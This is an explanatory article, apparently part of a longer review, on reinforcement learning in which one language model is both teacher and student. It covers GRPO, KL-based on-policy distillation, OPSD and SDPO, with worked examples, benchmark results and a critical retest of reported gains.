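# One model as both teacher and student in reinforcement learning: self-generated data, self-grading and unequal reasoning effort

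## What does it mean for one model to be both teacher and student?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then put it through post-training, which turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions, solves problems and uses tools. Post-training needs practice problems, good answers and judgements on the model's attempts. At first people supplied most of these, and later much of the supply came from stronger models. In many recent pipelines they come from the model being trained. That model is then both the teacher, which produces the training signal, and the student, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) the training changes. After training, the student has to work without the teacher's help.

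One reason to use the same model in both roles is to save the expense of running a second, larger one. Leading labs also have no stronger model to learn from, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training. But the arrangement looks circular. The teacher and student have the same weights, so any improvement has to come from somewhere else.

### One training step on one problem

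In an ordinary reinforcement learning step, the student receives a maths problem, such as "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", and samples several complete answers, called rollouts, each with its reasoning and a final number. A checker compares each final number with the known answer, 24, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful rollouts more probable and those in failed rollouts less probable.

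How strongly should each rollout count? GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

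Suppose the student samples four rollouts and only one ends in 24. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a sound argument that ends in an arithmetic error. If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. *Motif 3* (2026) dealt with this by having the model attempt each candidate problem four to eight times beforehand and dropping the problems it never solved or solved too consistently.

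This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the student trains on text it has just sampled. Off-policy training uses text from elsewhere, such as solutions written by people or another model. A student that only continues other people's correct solutions gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. Lambert uses a result from imitation learning to show how these mistakes can compound. If the student errs at a small rate ε per step on the teacher's text, its expected loss over a sequence of *L* steps can grow as fast as ε*L*². With correction on the student's own sequences, the bound falls to ε*L*. Lambert says this is more of an analogy for language models, because their errors are differences between probabilities rather than plainly wrong moves.

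### Distillation and KL divergence

Distillation provides a denser training signal than a single reward at the end of a long rollout. In the original sense of the term, a student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token. Lambert notes that in everyday usage, it often means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

Matching distributions requires a measure of how far apart they are, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each token, and averages those logarithms with the first distribution's probabilities as weights:

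$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. If there are only two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with the teacher's distribution first (the forward KL) and about 0.51 with the student's first (the reverse KL). In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) explain that minimizing the forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while minimizing the reverse KL pushes it to settle on one of the teacher's preferred continuations, which can reduce variety.

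On-policy distillation combines this dense signal with the student's own rollouts. The student writes a rollout, and the teacher, without writing anything, assigns probabilities to the next token at every position. The optimizer then moves the student towards those probabilities. A cheaper version looks only at the token that the student actually sampled, and uses

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

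as the advantage of the token $y_t$, where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities given the same preceding text. Where the teacher finds the token more likely than the student did, the advantage is positive. The rest of the reinforcement learning machinery can stay as it was. One practical requirement is that both models cut text into the same tokens, which a copy of the student does automatically.

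### Reasoning effort

Two runs of the same model can also differ in reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. A mode, a prompt or a token limit can set it. Some models have a thinking mode that turns long reasoning on or off. Others come in separate versions. *InfiX-V1* (2026), for example, fine-tunes one base model into a non-thinking model that answers directly and a thinking model that writes out its reasoning first.

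The Chinese lab DeepSeek gave the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) three reasoning settings: no thinking, "Think High" and "Think Max". It trained separate specialists for these settings, with different length penalties and context windows during reinforcement learning. Think Max also adds an instruction at the start of the prompt to deliberate exhaustively. The American company Reflection sets effort with a number instead. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the finished model with its teachers mostly at effort 512. In both cases, one released set of weights can solve problems quickly or slowly, which matters when the same weights serve as both teacher and student.

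### The four jobs of a teacher

Lambert's survey of synthetic data finds that single models are reused to write prompts, generate answers, label preferences and verify results. The teacher's work falls into four jobs, depending on what the student receives.

| Job | What the teacher produces | Example with the divisor problem | What the student does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write problems | A new prompt | "How many divisors of 360 are perfect squares?" | Attempts it as extra practice |
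| Supply answers | A worked solution, or only a final answer | A factorization of 360 that leads to 24 | Imitates the solution, or earns reward for matching the answer |
| Grade | A score, or a choice between two rollouts | "Correct, but one step lacks a reason" | Receives the grade as its reward |
| Give token-level targets | Probabilities for the next token at each position | A high probability for "24" after a correct product | Moves its own probabilities towards them |

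A pipeline can give one model one or several of these jobs. For example, on tasks without a simple automatic check, DeepSeek-V4 grades rollouts against written criteria while it is being trained. This replaces the usual separate reward model, a network that outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading together with its answering. DeepSeek credits this design with robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations. However, the model is grading its own kind of text, which matters if graders show self-preference, a tendency to score their own text above equally good text by others.

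### How can an equal teacher have an advantage?

If the teacher has the student's weights, reads the same prompt and scores the same rollout, the two distributions match at every position. The KL divergence is then zero, and the student's weights don't change. In Robert and Qader's derivation, the push on each token's score is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is zero here. A model that imitates an unfiltered sample of its own answers also gets no push in any direction on average, because the sample already reflects its probabilities.

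So something besides the weights has to differ, and that could be the information each role receives. The teacher's prompt can include privileged context, such as a reference solution or an error message, that the student won't have when it is used. Robert and Qader describe such a teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed". Two methods from 2026 work this way. In OPSD, the teacher sees a reference solution, and in SDPO, it sees feedback from the environment or a successful rollout. Lambert describes a commercial use in Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor. A judge checks the model's work against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds a bug. Training then moves the model towards what it writes after the hint, until it can do the same without the hint.

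The teacher can also outperform the student by using more computation to reason, without any outside information. At higher effort, the same model can try a factorization, find a mistake and start again. What it gets right can then become a training target for the student, which answers at lower effort.

The advantage may also come from drawing many samples. If the student solves a problem one time in five, eight independent rollouts contain at least one correct solution about 83% of the time. A correct solution is easy to pick out if there is a known answer or a set of tests to check against. Otherwise, a pipeline can take a majority vote and use the winning answer as a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Votes can also serve directly as rewards. Either use helps only where the most common answer is correct.

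Finally, checking can be easier than producing. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them takes seconds. Likewise, a model may recognise that a proof is broken even if it could not have repaired it. How much easier checking is depends on the task, and judging an essay may be hardly easier than writing one.

These advantages often occur together, but a reference solution or a test result adds information from outside the model, while longer reasoning, voting and self-checking only make better use of what the weights can already produce. Those three may still help a great deal, but an error that the model makes consistently can remain after all of them.

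### Earlier forms of self-teaching

Most of these ideas predate current reasoning models. Robert and Qader trace privileged context back to a 2009 theory by Vapnik and Vashist of learning with information available only in training. An early influential version for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner, from Zelikman and colleagues' *STaR* (2022). It starts with questions that have known answers but no worked reasoning. After seeing a few examples, the model writes a rationale and an answer for each question, and the pipeline keeps the rationales that reach the correct answer. When the model fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and works backwards to write a rationale. The pipeline then fine-tunes the model on both kinds of rationale and repeats the process.

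This loop already uses extra information and selection from samples, and its limits follow from that. The first round needs some successes to build on, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not get started even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a guess is right half the time, so many poor rationales pass the filter. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, says that STaR's focus on accuracy often does serious harm to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

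Context distillation is closer to today's token-level methods. Developers generate answers with helpful text in the prompt, then train the model to give similar answers without that text. Snell and colleagues argued in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) that a model can absorb instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning this way. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a recent use of the technique for front-end programming tasks. Upstage generated solutions with detailed guidance on good practice and suitable libraries, then simplified or removed that guidance for training.

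In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B generated candidate answers and scored them itself. It was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen by score, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions, and it had also become better at grading. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that the approach was weak in mathematics, and addresses this by having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

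### Specialist copies in industrial training

The most prominent method related to self-teaching in the technical reports of 2026 uses several copies of one model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model, then trained copies of it, mostly by reinforcement learning, to specialize in domains such as search, coding and mathematics. In the last stage, the student wrote rollouts across all the domains, and the specialist for each domain scored that domain's rollouts token by token. Xiaomi used this method to address what it calls a see-saw effect, in which training one skill makes others worse.

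The pattern spread quickly. DeepSeek replaced a mixed reinforcement learning stage with it and used more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4. Upstage used twelve teachers, Motif used seven and Reflection used two. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same pattern in Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

The companies disagree about how to compare the student with its teachers and whether to also reward correct outcomes. The objective for Xiaomi's MiMo uses only the tokens that the student sampled. DeepSeek considers such estimates noisy and prone to instability, so it compares the full distributions. Motif's software supports both methods, but the company chose the sampled-token version. Xiaomi by default adds a reward for correct outcomes to the teachers' scores. Upstage omits this reward on the grounds that each specialist's distribution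 already reflects the rewards used to train it. Omitting it also saves computation, because GRPO needs a group of rollouts per problem, while distillation can work with one. Upstage accepts that this choice gives up some chance of surpassing the teachers.

Reflection's results suggest that a student can sometimes surpass its teachers. Its merged model used no outside reward during distillation, yet it scored 67.1 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 62.2 for the specialist that taught it. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, it scored lower than the specialist, 40.2 against 43.4. Distillation may not account for all the gains, because the student had first been fine-tuned on the combined data of both specialists.

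Consolidation gets harder when the copies drift apart. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the video company Kuaishou with six specialists that had gone through heavy fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Before distillation, student and specialist shared between 69% and 86% of their 32 most probable next tokens, depending on the domain. Plain multi-teacher distillation recovered only 30.0% of the specialists' average gain over the student. The best earlier method recovered 79.8%, and the new recipe, which starts by averaging the weights of the student and all the specialists, recovered 97.0%. These differences are small in absolute terms. The specialists averaged 73.67 points and the student 70.10, so the improvement from 79.8% to 97.0% is about 0.6 points. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) limits drift while the specialist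 is still in training, using a penalty that keeps it close to the student.

This is not strict self-teaching, in which teacher and student have the same weights. A specialist starts from the same model as the student, but training on thousands of test results or graded answers has since changed its weights. That training lets it score a rollout better than the student can, without needing a hint, longer reasoning or extra samples. Distillation then transfers what the specialist learned to the student.

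The distinction is not sharp, though, because some teacher pools include the student itself. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the teachers of the later model MiMo-V2.5 include a frozen snapshot of the student, used to keep the student stable on prompts where the specialists would pull it away from familiar behavior. Such a teacher is no better than the starting student and mainly limits how much it changes. Xiaomi's figures for MiMo-V2-Flash show how little improvement to expect from this kind of teacher. On five of twelve benchmark entries, the best available teacher was the student itself, and the changes in score ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 4.1. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best teacher was a reinforcement-learning specialist, and the student's score rose from 89.3 to 94.1.

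Even OPSD satisfies the strict definition only until the first update, because its teacher keeps the initial weights while the student's change. In SDPO, the teacher can instead follow the student slowly, through a running average of the student's weights. Unlike in the industrial recipe, the teacher in both methods never receives separate training, so anything it adds must come from the context it sees.

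## How does a model correct its own answers token by token, and do the gains last?

OPSD and SDPO both make a model reread its own answer with extra information in the prompt, then train it towards the corrections it makes with that information. Two groups proposed the methods independently in January 2026, and each reported that its method generally matched or beat GRPO. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later retested both. It reproduced SDPO's advantage on the coding problems used in training, but found that the advantage did not carry over to new problems.

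### One step of OPSD

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed OPSD for maths problems that come with worked solutions. One training step on one problem runs as follows:

1. The student reads the problem and samples one answer of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student's answer goes after this prompt, as though the teacher had written it. In a single pass over the text, the model computes the probabilities it would give to the next token at every position. It writes nothing new.
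3. The model makes the same pass with the student's prompt, which has no reference solution.
4. The training program measures how far apart the two distributions are at each position and averages the result over the answer. The optimizer then changes the student's weights to bring its distributions closer to the teacher's, and leaves the teacher alone.

One example in the paper asks for the derivative of 3*x*² + 2*x* − 5 at *x* = 2. The teacher's prompt includes the worked solution, which finds the derivative 6*x* + 2 and the answer 14. If the student writes "6*x* − 2", the teacher will probably give the minus sign a much lower probability than the student did, so the correction falls mainly on that token. GRPO would instead give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage.

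The loss that the optimizer reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat{y}|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the problem, $y^*$ is the reference solution, $\hat{y}$ is the student's answer, and $\hat{y}_{<n}$ is the part of that answer before position *n*. The expectation averages over problems and sampled answers. Only the student's distribution $p_S$ depends on θ, the weights being trained. The teacher's distribution $p_T$ uses the initial weights, which stay frozen because Zhao and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

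The teacher's distribution comes first in the divergence, which makes this the forward KL. It worked better than the reverse KL in tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the open Qwen3 models used. The model started at 36.7% on the 2025 AIME. With the forward KL it scored 43.9% after 50 steps and 41.1% after 100, compared with 37.5% and 35.0% with the reverse KL. Comparing full distributions also worked better than scoring only the sampled tokens, though it needed more memory. On Qwen3-4B, the share of 2025 AIME problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 84.1% with full distributions and 82.1% with sampled tokens. OPSD also caps how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss, so that stylistic words don't dominate it.

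The method needs no second model during training, but it relies on reference solutions with reasoning written by a more powerful model. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the teacher can't give useful guidance on problems beyond the model's understanding, even when it can see the solution.

### What happens at a single token

Suppose the student has reached a point in its answer where the only plausible next tokens are "wait", "so" and "thus". For each token, the table shows the probabilities under the teacher and the student, the contribution to the forward KL, and the gradient on the token's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability).

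| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to forward KL | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.183 | +0.3 |
| so | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ +0.416 | −0.3 |
| thus | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a divergence of about 0.233. Ignoring the cap on contributions, the gradient for each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so the score of "wait" goes down, the score of "so" goes up, and the score of "thus" stays the same. If the three scores moved by exactly these amounts, the student's probabilities would become about 0.38, 0.42 and 0.21, and the divergence would fall to 0.088. In a real update, the scores don't change this neatly because all positions in all answers share the same weights.

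The loss measures only how much the student disagrees with a model that was given the solution, not whether the student's answer was right. That model has less need to write "wait" than a student that has to find the solution and may need to check its work. This is one way the method can damage long reasoning.

### How SDPO differs

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed SDPO for tasks where the environment returns more than a pass or fail, such as an error message from a program. The student samples several attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the teacher's prompt includes it as a correct solution. Otherwise, the prompt includes the environment's feedback on the failed attempt. When every attempt fails, GRPO learns nothing, but SDPO can still use the error messages.

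In one example, Qwen3-8B is prompted to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. It writes a correct function, then receives the feedback "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer with this feedback but no corrected program in the prompt, its probabilities drop at a few tokens around what is now an error and barely change elsewhere.

The basic SDPO loss puts the student's distribution first, which makes it a reverse KL:

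$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

The feedback is *f*, and sg ("stop gradient") makes the optimizer treat the teacher's distribution as fixed. Otherwise, the optimizer could reduce the loss by training the teacher to ignore the feedback.

This loss is closely related to ordinary reinforcement learning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, show that at a fixed position its gradient equals that of a policy-gradient method, the family to which GRPO belongs, in which each possible next token *a* has the advantage

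$$A(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) - \log \frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)}$$

In the three-token example, the reverse KL is about 0.25, so the advantages are −0.67 for "wait", +0.94 for "so" and +0.25 for "thus". The advantage for "thus" is positive even though the teacher and student give it the same probability, because its score is above the average across the student's options.

Hübotter and colleagues changed the basic loss to make training more stable and save memory. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and compared only the student's most probable tokens (100, for example) plus a term for the rest. The teacher is also updated during training. In the settings that Adhinarta and colleagues used to reproduce the science experiments, each update set the teacher's weights to 95% of their old values plus 5% of the student's. This slow average is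 a compromise. A frozen teacher gradually becomes out of date, as Robert and Qader point out, while one that copies the student at every step also takes on the student's errors.

### The published scores

Zhao and colleagues tested OPSD on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament), letting the models think before answering. They measured avg@12, the accuracy averaged over twelve answers to each problem. The table gives the mean score across the three exams.

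| Model | Before training | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The improvement on the smallest model is clear. On the other two, the result depends on the checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). OPSD's best scores are higher than GRPO's best, but its scores at step 100 are lower. Each exam's score in the "best" column also comes from the checkpoint that did best on that exam. For Qwen3-8B, the best AIME 2024 score came at step 100 and the other two at step 75, so no single checkpoint averaged 64.8. The closest, from step 75, averaged 64.3. On HMMT, this model rose from 43.9% before training to 45.8% at step 75, then fell to 43.3%. Zhao and colleagues note that training beyond 100 steps can make performance collapse.

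Choosing the best checkpoint makes GRPO look better too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored 31.6% on AIME 2024 at its best checkpoint and 28.0% at the end of training. A developer who can't test every checkpoint on the benchmark would not reliably get the higher score.

GRPO may also have performed worse here than it could have. On Qwen3-1.7B, more than half of its batches stopped giving any training signal within 100 steps, because all the answers in a group earned the same reward. Filtering the training problems beforehand, as Motif did, might have prevented some of this.

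SDPO's main result was on LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, where Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. On four sciences and a tool-use task, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from a different family. Much of that difference came from chemistry, where Olmo scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, GRPO did better on both models. These, too, are the best scores within five hours of training.

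### What the training costs

OPSD generates far less text than GRPO. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, OPSD generated one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. If every answer reached its limit, GRPO would generate 125 times as many tokens. Raising OPSD's limit to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because early tokens affect the answer's direction more than later ones.

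The saving in time is much smaller. With eight answers of up to 4,096 tokens for both methods, *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) measured 11.2 seconds per step for GRPO on Qwen3-8B and 20.6 for OPSD. In *RLCSD* (2026), which proposes a variant of self-distillation, a step on Qwen3-4B took 759 seconds with GRPO and 1,036 with OPSD. Scoring by the teacher took only about 10 seconds of the OPSD step, and OPSD spent less time than GRPO writing answers. Most of the extra time must therefore have gone into the rest of the step, probably computing the loss over full distributions.

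Neither comparison, however, used OPSD in its original form, with a single short answer. Adhinarta and colleagues did use that form, and their runs took up to two hours for 200 steps of OPSD and up to six hours for 500 steps of GRPO, or no more than about 36 and 43 seconds per step. So OPSD's steps take roughly as long as GRPO's when OPSD generates one short answer, and longer than GRPO's when its answers are longer. If OPSD saves time overall, it does so by needing fewer steps.

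Hübotter and colleagues describe SDPO's overhead as relatively small. SDPO samples a group of answers just as GRPO does and adds only the teacher's pass over each answer, which is much faster than generating one.

Even a modest overhead in training time can change which method scores higher. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared self-distillation methods with GRPO on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. In 112 of 120 comparisons, the alternative to GRPO took more training time, and in 58 of those 112 it also scored lower. After 100 training steps on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, one method, AgentOPSD, reached 68.1% and GRPO reached 58.1%. But in the time GRPO needed for those 100 steps, AgentOPSD reached only 37.6%.

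### Why thirty questions are too few

Each AIME year has only thirty questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Robert and Qader cite work in which changing only the random seed used for sampling shifted the same model's score by as much as fifteen points. Averaging twelve answers per question removes much of this randomness, but a method that happens to help with two or three of the thirty questions will still look like a general improvement.

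The two OPSD studies both tested Qwen3-1.7B before any training, with twelve answers per question and the same main sampling settings. Zhao and colleagues got 51.5% on AIME 2024, and Adhinarta and colleagues got 46.7%. This 4.8-point difference between two tests of the same model is larger than the average gain that Zhao and colleagues reported for either of the bigger models.

When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated OPSD with four training seeds per model, the mean over the three exams rose by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.3 for the 4B model and 1.9 for the 8B model. The 14B model, which the original study did not include, did not improve. The large gain on the smallest model therefore seems real, though the researchers attribute OPSD's gains more to the teacher's thinking mode than to the reference solution.

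These exams also call for caution because, according to Robert and Qader, some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, and even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models. They recommend repeating experiments on other model families, comparing methods using the same amount of compute, and including a control in which the teacher sees irrelevant information or none. Few early papers on self-distillation did all of this.

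### SDPO on new programming problems

LiveCodeBench has a set of test cases for each problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all the problems with half of each problem's test cases hidden, then evaluated on the same problems with every test case. This shows whether the student's programs pass tests it didn't train on, but not whether it can solve new problems.

Adhinarta and colleagues trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They otherwise followed the original setup, and trained three models for 200 steps with four seeds each. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

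| Model | SDPO, training problems with hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Training with SDPO greatly improved results on the training problems but not on new ones. Qwen3-14B's drop of 0.5 on new problems is too small to be meaningful, but Olmo's drop is large. Olmo ended at 21.0% on new problems with SDPO, compared with 34.1% with GRPO.

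The original result held up at 80 steps, roughly where the comparison by Hübotter and colleagues stopped. At that point, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems for all three models. On Qwen3-8B, for instance, SDPO scored 44.1% on the hidden tests and GRPO scored 41.2%. SDPO's progress then slowed while GRPO kept improving, and after about 160 steps GRPO had overtaken it on both Qwen models. On Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems.

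The likely explanation is memorization. When one attempt succeeds, the teacher re-evaluates the other attempts with that program in its prompt, so training shifts the model's answers towards that one solution. This helps on the same problem's hidden tests, since a program that meets the specification will usually pass those too, but it teaches the model little about other problems. In line with this, Qwen3-14B wrote fewer structurally different programs per training problem after SDPO than after GRPO.

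The retest does not count against using SDPO to solve one particular problem, since memorizing that problem then does no harm. Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO this way at test time, training the model on one very hard question until it found a solution. On questions where the original model had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions.

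### What SDPO does to other subjects

For the science and tool-use tasks, Hübotter and colleagues did keep separate test questions, so their scores measured performance on new questions from the same subject. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. The last two columns of the table below give the average change on the four subjects the model did not train on.

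| Trained on | Accuracy before | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Within the training subject, SDPO and GRPO finished with similar averages, 66.1% and 67.0%. SDPO often improved faster at first and kept a clear lead in chemistry. However, every SDPO run on a science subject substantially reduced performance outside that subject. After training on physics, accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, although this figure varied a lot between seeds.

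A difference in learning rates may exaggerate the contrast between SDPO and GRPO. GRPO was unstable at SDPO's learning rate, so Adhinarta and colleagues ran it at a tenth of that rate. A higher learning rate generally moves the weights further, which could account for some of SDPO's losses. Matching the learning rates, or stopping both methods at the same accuracy within the subject, would help settle the question.

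*DemoPSD* (2026) reports separate evidence of the same problem. It proposes an alternative to SDPO that follows the teacher less closely where teacher and student disagree strongly. Models were trained on one set of science questions and tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in a different format. SDPO's accuracy peaked early in all three GPQA subjects and then declined, most of all in chemistry, where it fell from 40.5% to 28.6%. DemoPSD's accuracy stayed stable and ended 7.9 points higher than SDPO's on average.

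In the SDPO paper, by contrast, Hübotter and colleagues tested their final models on other tasks and found that SDPO damaged earlier abilities less than GRPO did, as Robert and Qader report. Robert and Qader consider the disagreement in the literature unresolved because the studies used different protocols. The choice of other tasks may matter a great deal, and so may the length of training, because SDPO's accuracy peaks early in the newer experiments.

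### Do the corrections point in a useful direction?

The retest also examines the reasoning behind self-distillation. In theory, there is an ideal teacher for any student. It makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor and all wrong answers less likely by the same factor:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The reward *R*(*y*) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β controls how far the teacher departs from the student, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so they add to 1. If the student solves a problem 25% of the time and β is 1, the ideal teacher solves it about 48% of the time. This teacher keeps the student's variety because the correct answers stay in the same proportions to each other.

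Adhinarta and colleagues prove that training towards this teacher is equivalent, in direction, to increasing the expected reward. For the reverse KL, the argument is short. The gradient of the divergence is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, s(y)\, \big[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi^*(y)\big]$$

Here *s*(*y*) stands for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, the change in the weights that makes the answer *y* more likely. The difference in brackets equals log *Z* − *R*(*y*)/β by the definition of the ideal teacher. The constant log *Z* drops out because *s*(*y*) averages to zero over the model's own answers. This leaves −1/β times the gradient of the expected reward, so reducing the divergence moves the model towards higher reward. The forward KL gives the same direction with a different positive factor, $(e^{1/\beta}-1)/Z$.

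If a model with a solution in its prompt behaved like the ideal teacher, its corrections should move the student in roughly the same direction as reward-based training. To test this, Adhinarta and colleagues computed each method's gradient on training problems and measured its cosine similarity to the GRPO gradient on held-out problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. A very small training step with a method raises the held-out reward if the similarity is positive and lowers the reward if the similarity is negative.

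On programming with Qwen3-8B, GRPO's similarity was +0.121 and SDPO's was −0.167. SDPO was also below GRPO on the other two models, though for Qwen3-14B the uncertainty was too large to tell them apart. On maths with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.118 and every version of OPSD scored between −0.172 and −0.157. On maths with Olmo, neither GRPO nor OPSD differed clearly from zero.

The self-distillation gradients hardly varied between seeds, while GRPO's varied a lot. So self-distillation gives the steady signal its designers promised, but that signal seems to point in a poor direction.

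These numbers need care, because the held-out maths gradients used for comparison are noisy too. Adhinarta and colleagues measure noise by dividing the variance between seeds by the squared length of the average gradient. With four seeds, gradients that had nothing in common would give a value of about 4, and the held-out maths gradients gave values between 3.4 and 4.0. Noise on that scale pulls every similarity towards zero, which helps explain why even GRPO's similarities are low, but it doesn't easily explain why OPSD's are consistently negative on the Qwen models.

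A larger difficulty is that the test failed to predict the outcome in maths. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a negative similarity on Qwen3-8B, yet the trained student did much better on the same exams when it answered without thinking. The comparison applies only to a tiny first step from the original weights, and a full training run can change the model quite differently. The proof also covers whole answers and exact divergences, whereas OPSD and SDPO work token by token, ignore how a changed token would alter the rest of the answer, and truncate or cap parts of the loss. A poor update direction could come from these shortcuts as well as from the teacher.

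The retest covers two model families, up to 14 billion parameters, and only tasks with checkable answers. It leaves out newer methods that combine self-distillation with an ordinary reward. Liu and colleagues argue for combining them because, without a check on correctness, a teacher may approve tokens that look sensible in an answer that is wrong overall. Their method, SDPG, keeps GRPO's reward and applies the teacher's corrections only to answers that scored above their group's average. At the final checkpoint, after 400 steps on Qwen3-4B, one version scored 38.0% on AIME 2024 and 32.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.0% and 24.2% for GRPO. These gaps are larger than the gains from picking a good checkpoint, but the teacher read solutions written by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

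## What does a student gain from a teacher that reasons longer?

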